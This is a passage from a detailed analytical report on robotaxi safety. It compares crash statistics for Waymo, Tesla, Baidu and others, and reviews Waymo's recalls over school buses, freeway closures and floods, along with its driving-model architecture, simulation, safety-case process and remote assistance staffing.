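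As with any supervised system, the figure measures the software and the human together. Drivers also decide when to switch the system on. If they prefer to use it on easy roads and in good weather, collisions in harder conditions will count as ordinary driving.

Tesla's figure for human drivers also has problems. Tesla divides federal estimates of all miles driven by the number of vehicles in collisions, which it takes from several government sources. One of these samples only police-reported crashes in which a passenger vehicle was towed. Tesla learns of its own collisions from its cars, so the two figures may not count the same events. Vehicle age probably explains some of Tesla's advantage too, but far less than a factor of nine, since newer cars in the Swiss Re data had only about a fifth fewer claims than cars in general.

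The share of supervised miles driven off the highway also rose from 36% to 42% in a year, according to Motorhead. City streets have more crashes per mile, so this shift alone could make the overall figure worse without any change in the software. Serious crashes also remain common in a fleet of this size. The federal reports include 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026.

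### What Baidu's figures allow

Apollo Go's 390 million autonomous kilometres (242 million miles) are close to Waymo's rider-only total, but they include testing. In London, for example, Baidu is still running road tests with Uber and Lyft. 杨 reports that fully driverless orders in Shenzhen grew by about 170% in one quarter and that Baidu doubled its fleet in Dubai, where it runs a driverless commercial service. Neither figure measures how many miles the cars drove with nobody at the controls.

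On 17 November Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit that driverless taxis have a safety record about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). Li seems to have been speaking of robotaxis in general, but the headline of Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) applies the claim to Baidu's own fleet. A tenfold improvement would be one nine, which is between Waymo's gain for injury crashes and its gain for serious ones, so the size of the claim is believable. But the claim came without crash counts, a definition of a crash or a crash rate for human drivers, so nobody outside Baidu can check it. In its quarterly results, Baidu describes the safety record only as excellent.

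### Comparing crash types without mileage

Jang's comparison of crash types, which needs no mileage data, also includes these companies' American crashes. Jang reduced 3,773 federal filings to 2,450 separate crashes from 2021 to 2026, and compared the 828 from before 2025 with the national sample of human crashes. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the crash descriptions. Jang used two filters to exclude crashes too minor for police records. One kept only crashes with an injury, a tow or a deployed airbag, and the other kept only crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang counted a difference only if it appeared with both filters.

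The number of companies the study covers depends on one field in the federal form. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "none" as the driver type, while Cruise always entered a remote operator. Selecting only "none" gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Jang therefore repeated the analysis with remote operators included, which added 120 crashes and reduced Waymo's share to 79%.

Single-vehicle crashes and turning crashes were underrepresented relative to human driving, with or without the other companies' data. In data almost entirely from Waymo, the share of turning crashes was 0.09 to 0.32 times the human share, compared with 0.23 to 0.46 times when the other companies are included. The other companies' crashes thus looked somewhat more like human ones. This may have more to do with where they drove than how they drove, because the gap nearly vanishes when Jang adjusts for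 intersections, lighting and speed.

The rear-end crashes are better evidence on whether Waymo is a special case. With Waymo excluded, driverless cars ran into the vehicle in front about once for every seven times that another vehicle ran into them from behind. The 95% interval for this ratio is 0 to 0.45, compared with a human ratio of 1. This estimate is based on few crashes, but it suggests that other companies' cars also seldom run into the car ahead.

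Driverless cars were also stopped unusually often at the moment of impact. In sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, 65% of the driverless cars had stopped, compared with 6% of human-driven cars. This is consistent with other vehicles scraping past cautious cars, but it could also mean that driverless cars stop in awkward places.

Some apparent differences were false. Reversing crashes at first looked ten times as common among driverless cars only because companies often tow their cars after slight bumps. Jang's results describe the mix of crashes, not how often they happen, so they can't show that Cruise or Zoox was safe.

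### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Waymo and Tesla disagree about how to engineer a self-driving car. Waymo combines cameras with radar, lidar and detailed maps it makes in advance. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras and an end-to-end network, a single trained model that turns images into driving decisions.

Adding different types of sensor can make a car more reliable because they fail in different conditions. Darkness hampers a camera but not lidar, which supplies its own light, and fog affects radar less than either. Suppose that a camera system and a lidar system each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss one hazard in a million, a gain of three nines. But if lidar also misses a tenth of the hazards that the camera misses, both miss one in 10,000, a gain of only one nine. Such overlap is likely when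 the hard part is understanding the scene. Zoox's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and one still drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke. Maps also help a car that can't see the lane markings, but they mislead it after roadworks move the lanes.

Tesla says the extra equipment is expensive and unnecessary. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software: "You can have safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras." The evidence at the time was very thin, because human drivers in Austin would have had only about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and would have had none 29% of the time. The federal reports also list nine driverless Tesla crashes by the end of July, which Tesla evidently did not consider notable.

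The later 3.1 million miles are much better evidence, and make it likely that cars with only cameras can injure fewer people than average drivers do, at least in the places and hours that Tesla chose. They are too few to show that cameras alone are as good as cameras with lidar. Tesla would need to match Waymo's injury rate to show that, and a fleet with twice Waymo's rate would have to drive about 15 million miles before the difference became clear.

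Even a clear difference would not show that the sensors caused it, because the two companies also use different maps, training data, software and remote staff. Isolating the effect of lidar would require testing comparable systems with and without it on the same roads.

### Fleets at different stages

Waymo's cars had three injury crashes in their first 7.1 million rider-only miles. At that rate, Tesla's cars would have had about 1.3 by 18 October. They had none or one, which is similar to Waymo's record at the same mileage. But Waymo had driven those miles by October 2023, while Tesla began its driverless service in 2026, after several more years of progress in machine learning.

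Differences in caution are just as hard to adjust for. A company can lower its crash rate by avoiding difficult junctions, closing at night or having the car stop whenever it is unsure. Passengers benefit from those choices, but a ranking by crash rate would partly measure how much driving each company avoided.

The fleets still on the road are also a selected group. Cruise lost its permits after a serious crash, and a company whose test cars perform badly may never launch. The surviving fleets' records are therefore weak evidence of how a typical attempt to build a driverless car turns out.

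Waymo's record is enough to show that a learned system, with the right engineering around it, can beat average drivers on city streets. Tesla's early injury figures make it less likely that only Waymo can do this. They cannot yet show an improvement on serious injuries, because human drivers would have had less than one serious-injury crash in 3.1 million miles. Tesla would need to drive about 14 million driverless miles without such a crash, which would take until the spring of 2027 at its best weekly pace up to October. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote early this year that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one, according to Fortune (2026). That is too sceptical about Waymo but still true of Zoox and Apollo Go.

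## Incidents and recalls in unusual situations

A fleet can have few crashes and still fail repeatedly in particular situations. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into freeway lanes closed for roadworks, mostly without hitting anyone. Failures like these hardly affect crash statistics, so the best accounts of them come from recall filings and federal investigations.

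A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, with a plan to fix it. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so it has often finished the repair before filing the notice. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted six Waymo recalls by June 2026, and the company filed two more in November. The table lists the latest six.

| Filed | Situation | Cars | Remedy | What happened next |
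|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | New software | No further recall |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software | More violations |
| May 2026 | Flooded fast roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive | Service paused in two cities |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software | More incursions |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving for now | Software fix in development |
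| November 2026 | Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | New software | Too early to tell |

### Stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for school buses. American drivers must wait until the bus turns off its flashing red lights and folds in its stop arm, because children may be crossing.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, so it drove off. The fault appeared only when the old features and the new predictions worked together, so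 testing either alone could easily have missed it.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of a car passing a stopped school bus on 22 September, when the car slowed to 5 miles an hour and went on before the bus folded in its stop arm. A news report of a Waymo passing a bus in Atlanta on the same day prompted NHTSA to open a federal investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, in October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and by 17 November all 3,067 cars had it. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

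The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road, Government Technology reports. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children get on and off buses. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025).

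The correction did not end the violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, describes one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students, then asked the company's remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This failure differed from the one in the recall because the software stopped the car correctly, then accepted a person's wrong answer without checking it against the extended stop arms.

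Audacy reports another violation on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars to find out whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The correction may still have had some effect, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the correction was much longer and the fleet was growing.

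The Austin school district had counted 19 school bus incidents by late November and about two dozen by January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That is about five more in roughly seven weeks, which included the winter holidays, so the rate had not clearly fallen. The safety researcher Phil Koopman judged in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

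Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody catches it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

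Despite the improvement, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's explanation that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. According to SFist (2026), a passenger wrote that month that his car sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. This is only one account, but it fits the defect described in the recall notice, that a car might enter a closed zone and continue at speed.

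Waymo took its cars off freeways again and wrote new software to detect and avoid construction zones. It began installing it on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to NHTSA's summary, reposted as *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. Regular freeway service returned at the end of July.

That correction also failed. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day a Waymo tried to overtake Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, holding back every lane of a freeway, and drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's new filing lists eight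 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

California then banned Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has paused freeway rides everywhere but still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

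Waymo made two sets of changes in seven months, and the problem returned after each. One reason may be that lane closures can look very different from one another. A sign on a ramp, a row of cones with gaps in it and a line of slow police cars all mean that drivers must keep out, but software that recognises one may miss the others. Human drivers can usually work out what an unfamiliar barrier is for because they know why a road might be closed.

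### Floods, hand signals and chains

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Four days later it decided to issue a recall. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so this weakness may have been in the cars for four years before a flood exposed it.

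Waymo protects its passengers by keeping cars away from floods, but the software has not become any better at dealing with water. The restrictions also depend on predicting where the water will be. Hawkins reports that Waymo paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio a month later because of continuing problems with flooded roads.

Another recall followed a Waymo's collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car apparently moved off once it lost sight of the officer. A person would assume that the officer was still there and the last signal still applied. Waymo finished updating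 the software on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

The oldest recall in the table followed low-speed collisions with gates and chains. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), it covered software from before 7 November 2024, so Waymo had started replacing that software six months before it filed the recall. None of the later recalls concerns gates or chains, so the fix may have worked, although a few more harmless collisions would not necessarily have led to another recall.

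In several of these cases, the car slowed for the water, stopped for the bus or obeyed the officer before making a mistake. It had already detected what mattered, so better sensors would have done little to prevent the error. Some of the errors came from rules that are sensible in most traffic, such as making way for a bus or steering clear of a hazard, but the car followed them when something else was more important.

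### Two pedestrians

The most damaging failure of this kind involved Cruise. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran over her. The car stopped, but its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the right response to most minor collisions, because it clears the lane. A human driver would very probably have realised that someone was under the car, or at least got out to look.

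In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a crash. California had already suspended the company's permits, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had not shown officials the footage of its car dragging a pedestrian. The software change was never tested in a driverless service of any size, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

The second case is much less clear. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo said the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported that the child had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to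 a school.

Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child, and that in its computer model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Like the Chandler tests, that comparison covers only reactions, while NHTSA's question is about the speed itself. Under constant braking, a car's stopping distance is proportional to the square of its speed, so a car travelling at √(17² − 6²), or about 16 miles an hour, could roughly have stopped before reaching the child. Even if Waymo is right that its car reacted better than a person would, a careful driver might still have avoided the collision by slowing down near the school.

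### Many cars failing at once

Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet can all run the same software, so every car that meets the same road sign may misread it in the same way. Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, came after two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and the software mispredicted the pickup's movement both times.

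The freeway incidents also came in clusters. The accounts above describe 24 incursions, if the eight in the November filing include the three cars on Route 101. Eighteen of the 24 happened on four days, when groups of five, seven, three and three cars drove into closed lanes. The software therefore failed in fewer separate situations than there were incidents, but a single situation could put several cars at risk.

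Cars can also fail together because they depend on the same service. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at junctions until the company suspended rides. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* says the cars stalled because they could not drive without signals. Waymo, however, said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but that they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm this. With so many lights out, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

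According to that account, each car's request was reasonable, and the failure came from the requests all arriving at once. A company with enough staff for requests that arrive independently can still have far too few when one event affects the whole city. Baidu also had a shared failure in March 2026, when its cars halted across Wuhan.

Identical software also lets Waymo repair the whole fleet quickly. Waymo installed the school-bus correction on all 3,067 cars within 12 days of starting, and the flood restrictions took effect on the day of the incident. But the school-bus fault had reached the fleet in the same way, through an update meant to improve the cars. A fast repair also helps less when the company has not understood the fault. Waymo's first corrections for school buses and construction zones left part of the problem in place.

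### Why the crash rate hardly changes

Most of these failures involve no contact, so they don't count toward a crash rate. Even if they sometimes caused injuries, the rate would change little. From 1 October to 9 November 2026, when Waymo listed 11 closed-lane incidents, its fleet drove about 22 million miles. At its usual rate, the fleet would have had about 15 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 84 for human drivers. If one of the 11 incidents had also injured someone, the total would have been 16, which is 81% below the human figure instead of 82%.

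Most human crashes happen in ordinary situations, such as turning across traffic and following the car ahead, so these situations dominate the average crash rate. A system that handles them much better than people can have an excellent overall rate even if it is worse than people in a dozen rare situations. Waymo's public comparison excludes freeway driving, so it wouldn't include the freeway incidents even if they had caused injuries.

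An average can also hide a small chance of a disaster. A car that enters a work zone at highway speed could kill several people at once. Eleven incursions occurred without a collision, but by the rule of three, the chance of a collision could still be as high as about one in four per incursion. For the roughly two dozen school-bus violations in Austin, the same upper bound is about 12% per violation.

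The fleet's record also omits harms that involve no collision, such as a robotaxi blocking a junction for an hour. If the robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient gets worse, the record omits that injury too. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department had to keep its own log of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews, and it recorded dozens of cases.

California has begun to regulate this problem separately from crashes. Rules approved in April 2026 require companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. If the state published these orders and citations, researchers could use them for a partial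 count of failures that crash data omit.

### Missing rates and missing human drivers

Reports of single cases cannot show how often a failure happens, because they leave out the times the car did the right thing. Calculating Waymo's violation rate around school buses requires knowing how many times its cars encountered a bus with its signals on. Two dozen violations would be alarming in 100 encounters and much less so in 100,000. Mileage is a poor substitute, since a car can drive all night or all summer without encountering a school bus.

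The number of known cases also depends on whether anyone records or publicizes them. The bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms to film passing vehicles, and a district without such cameras would have recorded fewer violations for the same driving. Other cases came to light because a passenger posted about a ride or a bystander filmed the police. A robotaxi that dodges a patrol car becomes national news, while a human driver who does the same usually just gets a ticket. This publicity makes robotaxis look worse relative to human drivers, but failures that nobody films may be known only to the company.

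People also fail in these situations. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same school bus in Austin after the Waymo had stopped, four of them while the Waymo was still waiting. The NTSB chose this incident for its report because a Waymo had passed the bus, so it doesn't show that human drivers are worse. It does show that many people pass a stopped school bus even though the situation is easy for them to understand. People and the software may fail for different reasons, with people knowingly breaking a rule and the software misapplying one.

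Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said the company is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. When Waymo announced the recall, Peña pointed to 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That figure covers all pedestrians, most of whom are not children getting off a bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing doesn't include the numbers.

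Bus cameras could settle much of this, because they film human drivers as well as robotaxis. A school district could compare Waymo's share of the violations with its share of the traffic that met a stopped bus. Waymo evidently tracks its own violation rate, since its engineers noticed an increase in October 2025, but it has not published that rate.

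## What surrounds the learned driving model

Waymo has addressed some faults with new software and others by keeping its cars off certain roads. Both measures improve its crash record, as do the cars' sensors and maps and the company's remote staff. Knowing how these parts work together helps in judging how much the learned models contribute to that record.

### From sensors to a planned path

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three main learned components. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a labeled list of the objects around the car, and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that keep details the labels leave out. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, runs alongside the encoder and applies general knowledge to camera images. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane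 beside it is clear, the encoder's output may show an open path, while the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round. The world decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the vision-language model is too slow to control a car in real time and weak at judging where things are. It therefore gives hints about unusual scenes, such as an officer directing traffic by hand, while the encoder handles moment-to-moment driving. When a child runs into the road, the car has to react before the vision-language model finishes reasoning.

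The full models are too large to run in a car. Waymo therefore trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the behaviour of the full "teacher" models, a technique called distillation, and runs the students in its cars.

During training, corrections pass backwards through the whole chain, so an error in the final path can change how the encoder interprets the sensor data. A pure end-to-end system is trained the same way, but it may have no intermediate outputs between images and driving commands for engineers to inspect. Waymo's models also produce explicit objects, lanes and predictions along the way, and *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists written rationales among the outputs. Other software can use the list of objects to test whether a proposed path would hit one of them.

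### Checking the path

A separate validation layer in the car checks every path the driving model proposes and rejects those that break physical limits or traffic law or that risk a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent and a hard backstop, but it also says the layer is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. So the layer is partly learned too, although the limits it enforces are fixed.

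How much such a check adds depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the model. If it catches 99% of bad paths, it adds two nines of reliability. But if half of all bad paths come from objects the encoder missed, and the check relies on the encoder's list of objects, it catches only about half of bad paths and adds about 0.3 nines. Waymo's check may have this weakness, because Waymo says the main model's objects help with validation and the world decoder produces some of the signals used for it. The layer is probably much better at catching bad plans in scenes the car has understood than at catching misunderstandings of the scene.

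The school-bus and flood failures were the harder kind. Driving on after stopping for a school bus can be smooth and collision-free, and it is wrong only because of what the bus's signals mean.

### Sensors, maps and fallbacks

Waymo's sensors back one another up and also do different jobs. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures shapes, and radar measures speed.

Waymo's maps record the permanent features of a road in advance. The car uses them as an additional input. They help when visibility is poor and leave more of the car's computing power for whatever has changed. Like some other engineering that supports the driving model, the maps are partly learned, because Waymo updates them largely with learned models and its world decoder can produce map data as the car drives.

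When a part fails, the usual fallback is to stop somewhere safe. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the remote staff who help their vehicles, and the replies describe what happens if no help comes. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says that its cars have redundant computers, sensors and software, and that a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. A car that detects a collision is supposed to pull over whether or not staff have confirmed it.

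This fallback depends on the car correctly determining where it is safe to stop and whether it is safe to move. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while performing the same kind of manoeuvre.

### Operating limits

A company can also raise reliability by choosing where and when its cars drive. Suppose 1% of a fleet's miles, on flooded roads and near roadworks, produce 20% of its failures. If the company avoids those miles, its failure rate per mile falls by 19% with no change to the model. Waymo's flood restrictions and its freeway pause both work this way.

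Refusing trips in dangerous conditions makes sense for a taxi service, because a refused trip does much less harm than a crash. But it only works if the company can describe those conditions in advance and recognise them in time. The company can exclude all freeways from its map, for example, but it can't exclude a street where a water main has burst and nobody has reported it yet.

Regulators also set limits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a wider operating area and a new vehicle for Waymo in November 2025, according to a company filing. Waymo also had to update its passenger safety plan, which the state's utilities commission approved on 14 August 2026 in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*.

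### Simulation and the critic

Engineers can replay a recorded drive to new software, but the other vehicles in the recording will not react when the software drives differently. If the software brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind still drives as recorded. Waymo therefore relies on closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated traffic responds to what the software does.

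In February 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a generative model that creates such scenes, including the camera and lidar data a car would receive. In one example, the simulation starts from a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then continues with generated data as the Waymo car evades it. Waymo can train the driving model on events like this thousands of times through reinforcement learning.

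A learned "critic" scores driving in simulation and on the road, and flags poor behaviour, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Engineers generate better alternatives to use as training data, then test the resulting model in simulation, where the critic checks whether the problem is fixed. Waymo says it has simulated tens of billions of miles of driving, perhaps a hundred times the distance its fleet has driven on the road.

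Waymo says that without a good critic the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But according to Waymo's earlier post, the driving model, the simulator and the critic are all adapted from one foundation model. If that model has learned too little about how floodwater behaves, the simulator may generate unrealistic floods and the critic may rate driving into them as acceptable. More simulated miles would not expose the mistake, but a real flood would, which is roughly how Waymo discovered the weakness behind its May 2026 recall.

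### Removing the human driver

Waymo also tests on closed courses, where staff can stage hazards that would be too dangerous to arrange in traffic, and on public roads with trained operators at the wheel. Operators supervised most of the 20 million miles it had driven on public roads by late 2020, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. When an operator took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done without the intervention and counted any predicted contact along with the real ones. The simulations partly show which interventions prevented a crash, which would otherwise be unknown, but the results are only as reliable as the simulations.

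Waymo now argues that supervised driving and simulation cannot replace driverless miles, because a human at the wheel handles situations that the car would otherwise have to resolve by itself. If an operator steers past a badly parked van, for example, no one learns whether the car would have waited there for ten minutes. The argument favors Waymo, which has far more driverless miles than its American rivals, but it is plausible. Waymo's failures with school buses and lane closures were discovered in driverless service.

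Removing the operator can be reversed. Since California's ban in November, Waymo has gone back to putting trained staff at the wheel whenever its cars drive on freeways.

### The safety case and the decision to release

Before releasing a driving system, a company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo organises this decision around a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to release. For example, a company might claim that its cars avoid collisions at junctions, explain why certain tests would show this, and attach the results.

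*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), which compares several development methods, describes Waymo's approach as a cycle. Engineers try to build safety in during development. At release, they judge the system's predicted safety to be acceptable, and their confidence in it should grow as evidence arrives afterward. Waymo also assesses how credible its safety argument is, since a neat chain of claims can rest on weak tests.

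*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the tests, which measures how well the car avoids collisions. The test starts from a set of conflicts that could arise in the intended operating area. Engineers run the exact software they plan to release through each conflict in simulation, record collisions and the estimated risk of serious injury, and compare the totals with limits set beforehand. They also report how the area differs from earlier ones and which conflicts they had to add. The test can therefore reveal that a new release has become worse at a known type of conflict before any passenger rides with it, but it can reveal little about conflicts that nobody thought to include.

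Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company uses twelve acceptance criteria. They cover whether the car meets its stated requirements, how it performs in the places where it will operate, whether engineers have dealt with the known risks, and whether monitoring is in place to catch new ones. A steering committee and a safety board review the evidence. The same process applies to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. The announcement mentions targets for the remaining risk but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how strict the criteria are.

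After releasing software, Waymo checks whether the cars perform as well as it assumed when it approved the release, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. In the school-bus case, Waymo found the first violation through this monitoring, but only after the faulty software had passed the release process and reached most of the fleet.

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and found that the programme follows an industry guide and satisfies an international standard for safety cases. The audit is good evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process. But the auditors examined how the company makes and manages its claims, and an orderly process can still approve a faulty release. The crash record is much stronger evidence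 that Waymo's release decisions have usually been right.

### Moving to a new city

The Star reports that Waymo's service was in 15 American cities by August 2026 and that its cars kept meeting situations there that they had no preset response for. Streets, traffic rules and driving habits vary between cities, so a model that has learned to drive in one may misjudge situations in another.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model on human driving in Boston, then tested it in simulation on roads in Singapore, where people drive on the other side. The model had nine seconds in each trial to reach a point farther along the road, and it succeeded 42% of the time.

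The researchers then built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, without recordings of people driving there. Copies of the model drove among one another, gaining 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged the model from straying too far from what it had learned from Boston's drivers, since it might otherwise have reached its goals in ways no human driver would. The success rate rose to over 90%, and the model also drove more like real drivers in Singapore.

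A learned driving model can therefore adapt to a very different city from little more than a map. But a model that fails one nine-second trial in ten would fail on average once every 90 seconds. Most of those failures may not be crashes, since running out of time also counts, but a taxi service would still need several more nines of reliability. The model in the study also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so it avoided the perception errors that a real car makes.

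Moving between American cities is a smaller change, and Waymo's system appears to have handled it well. Of the five areas in Waymo's public figures, Austin, one of its newer markets, has the lowest injury-crash rate. The rate in Atlanta, another newer market, is between those of San Francisco and Los Angeles. But Waymo maps each city and reviews its readiness there before starting driverless service, so the figures don't show how the model would do in a new city without that preparation.

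### What remote staff may do

Remote assistance is the most disputed part of the supporting engineering. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says its agents do not watch the cars continuously and cannot steer or brake them. A car sends a question when a scene is ambiguous, and the next available agent with the right training answers. The question may be as simple as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. In harder cases, the agent may suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car can wait before taking it or not take it at all. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before taking the suggested route.

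If a Waymo car stops in a fast lane, a specially trained remote agent can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. Waymo said in February that it had never used this tool outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Some of its robotaxis have crashed under remote control.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 agents were on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents were in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that no other company in Markey's inquiry used staff abroad.

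Waymo's staffing level means that people could be doing only a small part of the driving. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or about 267,000 hours at an average of 15 miles an hour. Even if the agents never rested, they could give each hour of driving at most 2.6 minutes of attention on average.

### How often the cars ask

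All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles get remote help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said only that requests per mile had fallen considerably and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

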